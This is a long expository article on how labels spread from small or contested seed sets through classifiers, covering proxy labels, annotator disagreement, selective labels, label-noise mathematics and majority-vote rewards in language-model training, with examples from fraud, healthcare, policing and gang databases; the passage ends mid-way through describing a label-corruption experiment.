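# Label propagation from contested seed sets and how errors compound in learned classifiers

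## Seed labels and the ways a classifier extends them

Label propagation, in the broad sense, is any procedure that extends labels from a small number of cases to many more. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that takes a description of a case (a transaction, an email, an X-ray) and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers give a learning algorithm cases already labelled with their classes, and the algorithm adjusts the program until its output matches these training labels. The developers hold back other labelled cases and count how often the finished classifier agrees with their labels, called the test labels. The classifier learns what "fraud" or "tumour" means only from its training labels, and the test labels often come from the same source.

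With two classes, such as fraud and genuine, a classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a genuine case that it marks as fraud, and a false negative is a fraud that it marks as genuine. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, and it can be high even when a classifier is useless. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (ICO, 2023), guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of an inbox where 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that marks every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses card data in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, so a program that approved everything would be right about 99.8% of the time. If a classifier flags 50 of 10,000 such transactions, and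 catches 15 of the 20 frauds among them, it has made 35 false positives and 5 false negatives. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are fraud, is 30%. Its recall, the share of frauds that it finds, is 75%.

A seed set is the initial collection of labelled examples from which a system derives all its other labels. For example, a payments company's fraud team might check its first 500 flagged accounts by phoning the holders, then mark each account as fraud or genuine. The company doesn't have the staff to do this for its other million accounts, so it trains a classifier on the 500 and uses it to label the rest. Seed sets are small because people have to check each example. The detection system that Carcillo and colleagues studied raised 100 alerts a day for its investigators, and at that rate checking 500 accounts would take five days. The 500 accounts are also an unrepresentative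 sample, since they were chosen only by an older scoring rule or an analyst's hunch, and any type of fraud that nobody thought to flag is missing.

Researchers in other fields also use the term. Those who measure bias in text, for example, start from short lists of seed words. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) lists seven ways of choosing these words, including reusing a list from an earlier study, but advises against reusing a list without checking it first.

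### Kinds of label

Some of the 500 labels will be open to dispute. In one case, a cardholder lent a card to a nephew and later denied the purchases. One analyst labels this "fraud", while another would have labeled it "family quarrel". A label is contested if competent people disagree about whether it is correct, or about whether its source is a valid measure of what the label names.

Now suppose the team stops phoning and counts an account as fraudulent whenever a bank reverses a payment. The reversal is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest, as an arrest may stand in for an offence. The proxy is imperfect because some victims never notice the theft and some honest sales are reversed. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of automated decisions in which the outcomes a system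 records are always imperfect proxies for something it cannot measure directly.

Measuring how far a proxy has departed from what it stands for requires a reference label, which is a label obtained independently of the system being checked. The fraud team could get reference labels by investigating accounts drawn at random, regardless of their scores. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds a procedure on audits of this kind because the labels that fraud work ordinarily produces are selective and arrive late. Reference labels are easier to get for some questions than for others. A hospital can wait to see what happens to a patient, but the ICO warns that there may be no ground truth for whether a social media post is offensive. In that case, the best available reference is another opinion, formed independently.

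A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that developers then use for training. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a class of algorithms that treat model outputs as labelled samples. Unless developers give pseudo-labels a lower weight, a model's guess about an account counts as much in training as a label that took an analyst twenty minutes on the phone.

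Developers can make a pseudo-label by asking a language model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and taking the most common final answer as the label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that turns this vote into a reward. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it does not, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. Nobody supplies a correct answer. This works well when the model is right more often than it is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that otherwise, extra samples make the vote more stable but do not correct it. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a vote of 5 samples gives the wrong label about 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 samples gives it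 about 85% of the time.

### How labels travel

Seed labels can be extended to other cases in several ways. On a graph, each account is a point, lines join similar accounts (same device, same delivery address), and labels spread along the lines from the seeds to their neighbours. De Aquino Afonso and Berton (2020) point out in *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning* that wrong labels spread too. In positive-unlabeled learning, the subject of Bekker and Davis's *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020), the team has some confirmed frauds and a pool of accounts of unknown class, and must learn to tell frauds from genuine accounts without any confirmed genuine examples. In self-training, a classifier labels the pool, trains again on the seeds and these pseudo-labels, and repeats. According to *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), this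 loop runs until performance stops improving.

Reward models extend a different sort of judgment. People compare pairs of responses, a model learns from the comparisons to score any response, and those scores are used to train another model. Labels also spread by copying, when a dataset mixes human and model labels and later users cannot tell them apart. A decision based on a label can also determine what data can be recorded afterwards. Pagan and colleagues give the example of lenders, who learn about repayment only from the applicants they lend to. When a model's output affects the data used to train it or its successor, this creates a feedback loop. Such loops can reinforce a bias, but the same paper finds that they can also reduce one.

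### What "compounding" can mean

"Compounding" can mean that label errors reach more cases, that the error rate rises from round to round, or that the errors get harder to see. Any one of these can happen without the others.

The reach of seed errors is the number of wrong labels they lead to, which can grow while the error rate stays the same. If 50 of the 500 seed labels are wrong, an error rate of 10%, and the classifier trained on them mislabels 10% of the million other accounts, it adds 100,000 wrong labels to the original 50. This is a serious change because the errors take much longer to correct. Even if the fraud team had a complete list of the mistakes and made 100 calls a day, it would need 1,000 days to correct the new errors, compared with half a day for the original 50.

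An error rate can keep rising only over several rounds of training. Suppose each new classifier learns from its predecessor's labels, reproduces every error in them, and gets a further 3% of the correctly labelled cases wrong. The error rate goes from 10% to 12.7%, then 15.3%, then 17.9%, and eventually approaches 100%. Now suppose each round also corrects half the errors it inherits, because most cases that resemble a mislabelled one have the right label. With the same 3% of new mistakes, the error rate goes from 10% to 7.7%, then 6.6%, then 6.1%, and levels off a little under 6%. If each round corrects a share *r* of the inherited errors and gets a share *s* of the correct labels wrong, the error rate moves towards *s*/(*r* + *s*), rising if it started below that value and falling if it started above it.

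In real systems, *r* and *s* do not stay fixed, and repair is weakest for errors that follow a rule, because a model can learn the rule. When errors grow in pseudo-labeling, the problem is called confirmation bias. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes how a network overfits to its own wrong labels and its outputs "further deteriorate". *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar cycle in majority voting, where training rewards a popular wrong answer and its share of the vote grows over the rounds.

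Errors can also become harder to detect while their number and rate stay the same. Suppose the fraud team distrusts parcel-forwarding addresses and labels every account that uses one as fraud. In a test set of 1,000 accounts, this rule mislabels 100 honest customers, and all the other labels are right. The classifier has learned the same rule from the team's training labels. It agrees with the test labels on 980 accounts, so the company reports 98% accuracy. The true figure is 88%, because the 100 shared mistakes count as successes. A classifier that cleared those 100 customers and made the same 20 other mistakes would be right about 98% of the accounts but score 88%, so the company would probably reject it.

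The ICO describes a milder form of the problem, in which people think a system is highly accurate when it only reflects the average opinion of a set of labellers. More test labels from the same team would not help, because they would contain the same mistake.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Even good labels mislead if they come from an uneven sample. The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. *Comparison of methods for assessing effects of risk factors on disease progression* (Zhang, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who each have a 25% chance of entering a dataset. Only a quarter of them appear in it, so each one who does should count four times.

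Suppose the team at the payments company reviews a random half of the new accounts and a random tenth of the old ones.

| | New accounts | Old accounts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds among them | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 10% | |
| Accounts reviewed | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Weight | 2 | 10 | |
| Frauds after weighting | 200 | 50 | 250 |

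The fraud rate among the reviewed accounts is 105 in 600, or 17.5%, which is too high because the riskier group is over-represented. After weighting, the 600 reviewed accounts represent 2,000 and the 105 frauds represent 250, which gives the correct rate of 12.5%. The table uses expected numbers, and a real sample would vary around them. Bekker and Davis describe the same method for positive-unlabeled learning, where a confirmed positive gets a weight of one divided by its labelling propensity, the probability that a true positive with its features receives a label.

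The method depends on accurate selection probabilities. If the team believes it reviewed a fifth of the old accounts when it reviewed a tenth, it gives them a weight of 5 instead of 10 and arrives at an estimate of 15%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that, in their setting, weighting reduces the bias but removes it entirely only when the model of who gets selected is right. Choosing at random within the groups matters just as much. If the analysts had picked the 100 most suspicious old accounts and found 30 frauds among them, the weighted estimate would be 25%, which is twice the true rate and further off than the unweighted figure for the random sample.

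Very small review probabilities cause a different problem. If each old account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of review, the team would expect to review only one, and that account would carry a weight of 1,000. The estimate for the whole group would then be 1,000 frauds if that account was fraudulent and zero if it wasn't. *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates* describes how a few observations with large weights can dominate an analysis. Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. If the team wrongly marks an old account with a forwarding address as fraud, and that account has a weight of 10, the mistake counts ten times.

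Weighting cannot correct for a group with no chance of review, because the sample contains no cases from that group to weight up. This is a practical problem for fraud teams. Carcillo and colleagues say that choosing all investigations at random is impractical for any real fraud system, because too few would turn up fraud. Deng's procedure reserves some capacity for random audits, so that every auditable case has a known, nonzero chance of review. Auditing a case that the system would otherwise have handled alone takes an analyst's time immediately, but the resulting label may not arrive until much later.

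## Where disputed labels come from

Some labels are contested because the people who assign them disagree about a case. Others are contested because an institution recorded something useful for its own work that only roughly matches what the label names. Cases that nobody examined have no label, and the labelled cases may not be representative of them.

### When annotators disagree

Developers who want a classifier for hateful or unsafe text usually pay several annotators to label each example, then keep only one label for each. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that settle disagreements by simple majority and nine that discard the disputed examples.

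A label chosen by majority vote does not show how close the vote was. HateXplain is a public collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. A post that split them two to one gets the same label as one they agreed on. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the training posts. If all of these were two-to-one splits, the vote discarded about one rating in six. The losses were uneven, since annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts in the test set but only 36% of normal ones. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, they agreed that the post was harmful and differed only on whether it was hateful or offensive.

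The same researchers trained a language model on the majority labels. It matched the label on 69% of posts overall, but on about 80% of unanimous posts and 58% of disputed ones. Part of this gap may come from the test labels rather than the model, since three different annotators might have reversed many of the two-to-one votes. Training on the split itself (for example, two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive) made almost no difference to accuracy. A version that modelled 106 annotators separately did slightly worse on disputed posts, at 55%, but it was less confident when it was wrong. Its confidence in its mistakes on the hateful-or-offensive posts averaged 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

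Majority votes can also favour one group's judgment over another's. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Half the annotators for each post belonged to the group it was about, and half did not. The two halves disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members of the group saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often saw no harm where Asian annotators did. Existing moderation tools agreed with the targeted groups' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

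The 27.5% figure could reflect chance, because each half had only three people. If 70% of people both inside and outside the group would call a post toxic, two panels of three would reach opposite majorities about 34% of the time. But chance less easily explains the direction of the differences, and the researchers found statistically significant gaps between the two sets of ratings.

Other work finds weaker links between labels and the people who assign them. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined labels for US election posts and found generally small associations with demographics. The strongest was between political ideology and the label "speculation". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A toxicity dataset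 scored 0.27, and demographics helped to predict its ratings. A chatbot safety dataset with 123 ratings per item scored 0.24, but demographics predicted little of the variation, which suggests that people with similar backgrounds also disagree a good deal.

### Noise or information

Dataset builders traditionally treated disagreement as noise. The best argument for this view is that people make mistakes and voting removes many of them. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, shows how much apparent disagreement can disappear. Annotators initially gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and identified answers that were different but compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question.

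A single label also makes sense when the task is to apply a rule. *Web(er) of Hate* distinguishes prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one agreed interpretation, from descriptive ones, under which they give their own judgments. If a platform bans a list of slurs, an annotator who finds one of them harmless should still mark it.

The opposing view is that disagreement carries information about the example or the people reading it. Its best argument is that much disagreement remains after attempts to remove it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone could not explain it. Similarly, in most of the disagreements left in *ToxiREX*, annotators accepted that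 the other reading was valid.

HateXplain offers another test because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that, among pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Differences in where people draw the line between hateful and offensive would produce this pattern more often than careless reading would. The dataset has no demographic information, so it can't show whether those differences follow culture or individual taste.

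Some disagreement between annotators is error, and some reflects real differences in belief. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes the label should be from how consistently the annotator expresses that belief. Asking the same person again later can help tell the two apart, because a slip is more likely to change than a conviction. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) instead uses annotators' backgrounds in a statistical model that removes ratings that look like noise and keeps systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true labels better than traditional voting methods. But 78 of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, more than half, don't report who the annotators were. Annotators also disagree on the comparisons used to train reward models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement on over 30%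 of examples in two of these datasets and attributes less than a quarter of it to pure error.

### When the record measures something else

Many proxy labels come from records that an institution made for billing, staffing or prosecution.

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they often use a commercial risk score to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs because they reasoned that sicker patients need more care and so cost more. They had excluded race from its inputs.

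The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The score underestimated illness because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. To explain this gap, the researchers point to obstacles such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care.

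To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained new models the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

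Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy for health, because a condition enters the record only after somebody diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illness will go unrecorded, and the true gap could be larger than the study found. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were less healthy at any given score.

### Arrests and police records

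Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train the scores on arrests. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested arrest as a proxy for offending on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

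| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Geography explains much of these gaps, which may surprise readers who expect arrest data to overstate offending by Black people. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each place arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but when the two places are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders. A score trained on such data would underestimate the risk from people who offend where police make few arrests, and from sex offenders, since roughly three-quarters of the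 recorded rapes led to no arrest. The study covers only crimes known to police, so the true arrest rates are probably lower.

The bias can be in the opposite direction for offences that police find by looking for them. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. No single correction would fix police data, because the size and direction of the error depend on the offence and the place.

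Some police records also come from unlawful conduct. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed such software while under investigation or court-monitored agreements over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. An unlawful stop or a false report leaves a record that looks like any other, and it can distort later records too if forecasts direct patrols. The authors concluded that records from unlawful policing had gone directly into Chicago's system, but too little information was public to tell whether the same had happened in Maricopa County, Arizona.

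### Gang databases

Gang databases attach the disputed label directly to a person. CalGang, which police agencies across California share, held records on more than 150,000 people when the state audited it. To be added, a person normally had to meet two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos, wearing gang dress or admitting membership. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) compared the entries for 100 people with the files of four agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for 131 of the 563 criteria recorded for these people (23%), and for including 13 of the 100 in the database.

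The Sonoma County Sheriff's Office recorded that a man had admitted gang membership during a jail interview, but the interview record showed that he had denied being a current member and had asked not to be housed with the gang. Across the whole database, auditors found 42 people who, according to their recorded birthdates, were less than a year old when they were added. For 28 of them, one of the reasons listed was "admitting to being gang members". Agencies were supposed to delete a record after five years without new evidence, but 628 people had deletion dates beyond that limit, including 257 whose dates were more than 100 years away.

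The 23% figure measures missing evidence, not the share of people who were wrongly labelled. Someone with a badly documented entry may still belong to a gang, and a documented entry could still be wrong because the auditors accepted an officer's written opinion that a tattoo or a style of dress was gang-related. Nobody had reference labels to show which entries were correct. The database's overseers had asked for checks on only about 330 records a year, and the agencies that ran the system checked their own records.

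### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Labels can be accurate and still mislead if they exist only for cases that someone chose to examine. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Medical researchers already knew a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease and distorts estimates of how accurate other tests are. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

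D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while working on small loans. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the borrowers default. A new model would approve 700 applicants, including 550 whom the officers approved and 150 whom they refused. Of the 550, 40 defaulted.

The model would have rejected 50 of the lender's actual borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted. It would also have approved 150 applicants whom the officers rejected, and the lender can't know how many of them would have repaid because they never received a loan. If all 150 had repaid, the model's default rate would be 5.7%. If none had, it would be 27.1%. The officers' rate was 10%, so the lender can't tell from its records whether the model would have chosen better or worse borrowers. Collecting more records under the same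 officers would not narrow the range.

Selective labels also affect what a model learns. A lender wants to estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of default *Y* given the information *X* on the application. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on approved loans instead estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), where *D* = 1 means that an officer approved the loan. The two can differ greatly when officers know things that the application leaves out. For example, officers might approve applicants with no credit history only after meeting a reliable guarantor. Those borrowers mostly repay, so the model learns to predict a low risk of default for anyone with no credit history.

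Inverse-probability weighting can't repair this if the reasons for approval are missing from the data. The 2018 paper suggests counting the experts' refusal as a label where they consistently refuse a certain type of case. This is a sensible way to fill the gap if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the model will copy it.

A randomised trial can answer part of the question without that assumption. D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to people with or without an AI system's advice. If the outcome depends only on the decision and not on how someone reached it, the trial can measure exactly how the advice changes the quality of human decisions. For an AI system deciding alone, the trial gives only a range, though often a narrower one than ordinary records do.

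### Which errors follow a rule

Shared errors follow a rule common to many cases, and a classifier can learn that rule as though it were part of the task. Independent errors are unrelated to one another, so there is no pattern in them to learn. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the information available to the classifier predicts where the errors fall.

Annotators' accidental errors are mostly independent, so voting is good at removing them, but differences in where annotators set the threshold for a label are not independent. In *ModelCitizens*, the direction of disagreement depended on which group a post was about, which a classifier can usually infer from the text. If most annotators are from outside that group, a majority vote turns their tendency into the label and discards the ratings that would have revealed it.

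The cost proxy's error is also systematic, because spending falls short of need in a consistent way. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that if a proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent, additive noise, more information will generally improve a model's predictions of the true outcome. With a systematic error, more information can make them worse. They tested this by training two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 128 measures of current health, and the other added past spending and demographics, for a total of 150 measures. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size, because the extra information had helped the larger one predict spending at the expense of need.

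Some errors in CalGang, such as mistyped birthdates, were probably independent, but the unsupported criteria followed a pattern. Auditors found no adequate support for 8 of 11 entries that cited a reliable informant and 29 of 70 that cited a gang-related arrest, compared with 3 of 35 that cited a jail interview. Officials' explanations suggest why. A Los Angeles official said that the "reliable source" could be the officer who made the entry. When auditors questioned an arrest for illegal ammunition, a Sonoma official replied that "possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime", which assumes the membership the arrest was supposed to help establish. A classifier trained on such entries could learn to treat ordinary arrests as signs of gang membership.

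With selective labels, the recorded outcomes may all be correct, but a rule determines who gets a label. A lender has repayment records only for applicants its loan officers approved. If the officers refused people with no credit history and no guarantor, a model trained on those records can misjudge such applicants even when the records are perfect. Its mistakes will fall mainly on the people the officers used to refuse, and the lender has no repayment records for them that would reveal the errors.

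## Why shared labelling errors do more harm than random ones

For each kind of case, a learning algorithm estimates how often the training label is "fraud". Random mistakes distort all of these frequencies by the same formula, so the algorithm can still find the line between fraudulent and genuine cases. Mistakes that follow a rule distort the frequencies for only some kinds of case, which can move that line.

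### Random flips

Let *p* be the true probability that an account with given features is fraudulent, and suppose every label has the same chance *e* of flipping to the wrong class. An account is labelled "fraud" if it is fraudulent and its label does not flip, which has probability (1 − *e*)*p*, or if it is genuine and its label flips, which has probability *e*(1 − *p*). The total probability of a "fraud" label is therefore (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*.

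If *e* is 20%, a true probability of 90% becomes 74%, and 10% becomes 26%, but 50% stays at 50%. The noisy probabilities are closer together, but they keep their order and stay on the same side of 50%. The best boundary between the classes therefore doesn't move as long as *e* is below 50%. If *e* is 50%, every account has a 50% chance of the label "fraud", so the labels contain no information.

Random flips do increase the number of labels needed for learning. A flip rate of 20% shrinks the gap between any two probabilities to 60% of its true size. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the fraud team would need about 2.8 times as many. At a flip rate of 40%, it would need 25 times as many.

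*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) tested classifiers on data with deliberately flipped labels. On one artificial dataset, accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 88.5% when 40% of the labels were flipped. But on a heart disease dataset with just 270 patients, one of the paper's methods fell from 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than giving every patient the more common label.

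Even with plenty of data, an algorithm may not find the best boundary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, cite an earlier proof that random flips can make some common training methods for simple linear classifiers do no better than guessing. Random flips also badly distort raw counts when one class is rare. If 20 of 10,000 transactions are frauds and 10% of labels flip, 18 frauds and 998 genuine transactions end up labelled "fraud".

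### Flips that affect one class

Many records are wrong mostly in one direction. Suppose a company counts only reversed payments as fraud, misses a random 40% of frauds, and never labels a genuine account as fraud. An account whose true probability of being fraudulent is *p* then has a 0.6*p* chance of being labelled "fraud".

A true probability of 50% now appears as 30%, so the correct cut-off on the noisy scores is 30%. If the company keeps the usual cut-off of 50%, it will miss accounts whose true probability is between 50% and 83%. For example, among 1,000 accounts that each have a 70% chance of being fraudulent, about 700 are frauds but only about 420 are labelled as fraud, so the classifier gives each account a score of 42% and clears them all. More data would make the 42% estimate more precise but no closer to 70%.

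This error is easy to repair because the accounts are still in the right order. If fraud labels flip at rate *a* and genuine labels at rate *b*, the noisy probability of fraud is (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*, where *p* is the true probability. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also derives this formula. Natarajan and colleagues show that the correct cut-off on the noisy scores is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, provided *a* + *b* is less than 1, so the company needs only these two rates to correct the error. In this example *b* is zero, and 1 − *a* is the labelling propensity that positive-unlabeled learning has to estimate.

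### Flips that follow a feature

Some errors depend on the features of a case and still do little harm. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Menon and colleagues prove that if blur affects both classes equally and flips fewer than half the labels, the boundary where the two classes are equally likely does not move.

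Cut-offs other than 50% move when labels are equally likely to flip in either direction. Suppose a hospital recalls every patient with more than a 10% chance of a tumour, and 30% of the labels on blurry images flip. If the true chance of a tumour is *p*, a classifier trained on these labels would learn a probability of 0.4*p* + 0.3 for a blurry image. This is never below 30%, so the hospital would recall every patient with a blurry image. The right cut-off for these patients is 34%, but the hospital can't work that out without knowing the flip rate.

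A rule that pushes labels in one direction can also move the 50% boundary. Suppose that 10% of accounts use the parcel-forwarding addresses that the fraud team distrusts, and that 10% of those accounts are frauds. The team labels every fraud correctly but marks 60% of the genuine accounts with forwarding addresses as fraud. Only 5.4% of the company's labels are wrong, but 64% of the accounts with forwarding addresses are labelled fraud, so the classifier flags all of them. If 5.4% of labels had flipped at random, 14% of these accounts would have been labelled fraud, and the classifier would have cleared the whole group.

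More data makes the classifier more certain of the wrong answer, because the classifier learns more accurately how the team labels these accounts. With 100 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the share labelled "fraud" runs from about 55% to 73%. With 10,000, it runs from 63% to 65%.

A better algorithm would not solve this, because the labels would be identical if 64% of the accounts really were frauds and the team had made no mistakes. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) prove more generally that when flip rates can vary with both features and class, the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate, which only clean labels or strong assumptions about the data can remove. Experiments that flip labels at random can therefore make a method look safer than it is. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape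 of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calls any evaluation that ignores features optimistic for this reason.

### Why a model can learn from wrong votes

The same distinction applies when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a problem, and a program called the verifier rewards those it accepts as correct with 1 and the rest with 0. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the outcome under random errors depends on the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones. If the verifier misjudges both kinds at rate *e*, this difference is 1 − 2*e*. Errors mostly slow training if the difference is above zero, but more computing power doesn't help if it is zero or below.

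Majority-vote rewards replace the reference answer with the model's own most common answer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) asked why this often works almost as well as using reference answers, even though the vote is often wrong. Their explanation is that each update to the model combines many problems. For each problem, the algorithm computes a gradient, a direction of change in the model's parameters that would make the rewarded responses more likely. It then adds up the gradients for a batch of problems and applies them in a single update.

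A wrong vote on one problem has little effect on the combined update. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch of one training run, the researchers examined 76 problems with a wrong majority answer and calculated that the combined update would still raise the expected reward for correct answers on 82% of them.

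To measure the effect of wrong votes, they scored the same responses against the reference answers and called the result the gold update. They then split the majority-vote update into two parts:

*G*<sub>vote</sub> = (1 − *β*)*G*<sub>gold</sub> + *E*<sub>⊥</sub>

Here *β* is shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. *E*<sub>⊥</sub> is misdirection, a change at right angles to the gold update, and *R* is its length divided by the length of the gold update. The cosine between the vote's update and the gold update is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in partly opposite directions. For example, when *β* = 0.2 and *R* = 0.6, the cosine is 0.8.

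If each gold reward flips independently with probability *e*, the average update is (1 − 2*e*)*G*<sub>gold</sub>. This is the same factor that squeezed the fraud probabilities together, and it changes only the length of the update. For wrong votes, the paper proves that

*R*² = *ε* (*s*<sub>e</sub>²/*s*<sub>g</sub>²) × [1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*<sub>e</sub>] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*<sub>g</sub>]

where *B* is the number of problems in the batch and *ε* is the share with a wrong majority. The typical lengths of the error and gold gradients are *s*<sub>e</sub> and *s*<sub>g</sub>, and *ρ*<sub>e</sub> and *ρ*<sub>g</sub> measure how closely each kind lines up from one problem to the next. If the errors point in unrelated directions, *ρ*<sub>e</sub> is zero, and misdirection vanishes in large batches however often the vote is wrong. If they share a direction, *R* approaches a floor of *ε*(*s*<sub>e</sub>/*s*<sub>g</sub>)√(*ρ*<sub>e</sub>/*ρ*<sub>g</sub>),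 which no batch size can remove.

The table works this out for a vote that is wrong on a quarter of problems, with equal gradient lengths and *ρ*<sub>g</sub> = 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | *R* if errors are unrelated | *R* if errors line up as well as gold gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2,560 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

In the main model, before training, gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others. For majority-vote errors, the figure was 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward produced. The researchers also estimated the cosine between the vote and gold updates on five models, correcting for the only partial agreement between even two gold updates from different problems. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. Sampling error can push an estimate above 1, the maximum for a true cosine.

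They then corrupted gold labels in two ways, using the same responses from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The first method flipped labels at random. The second marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

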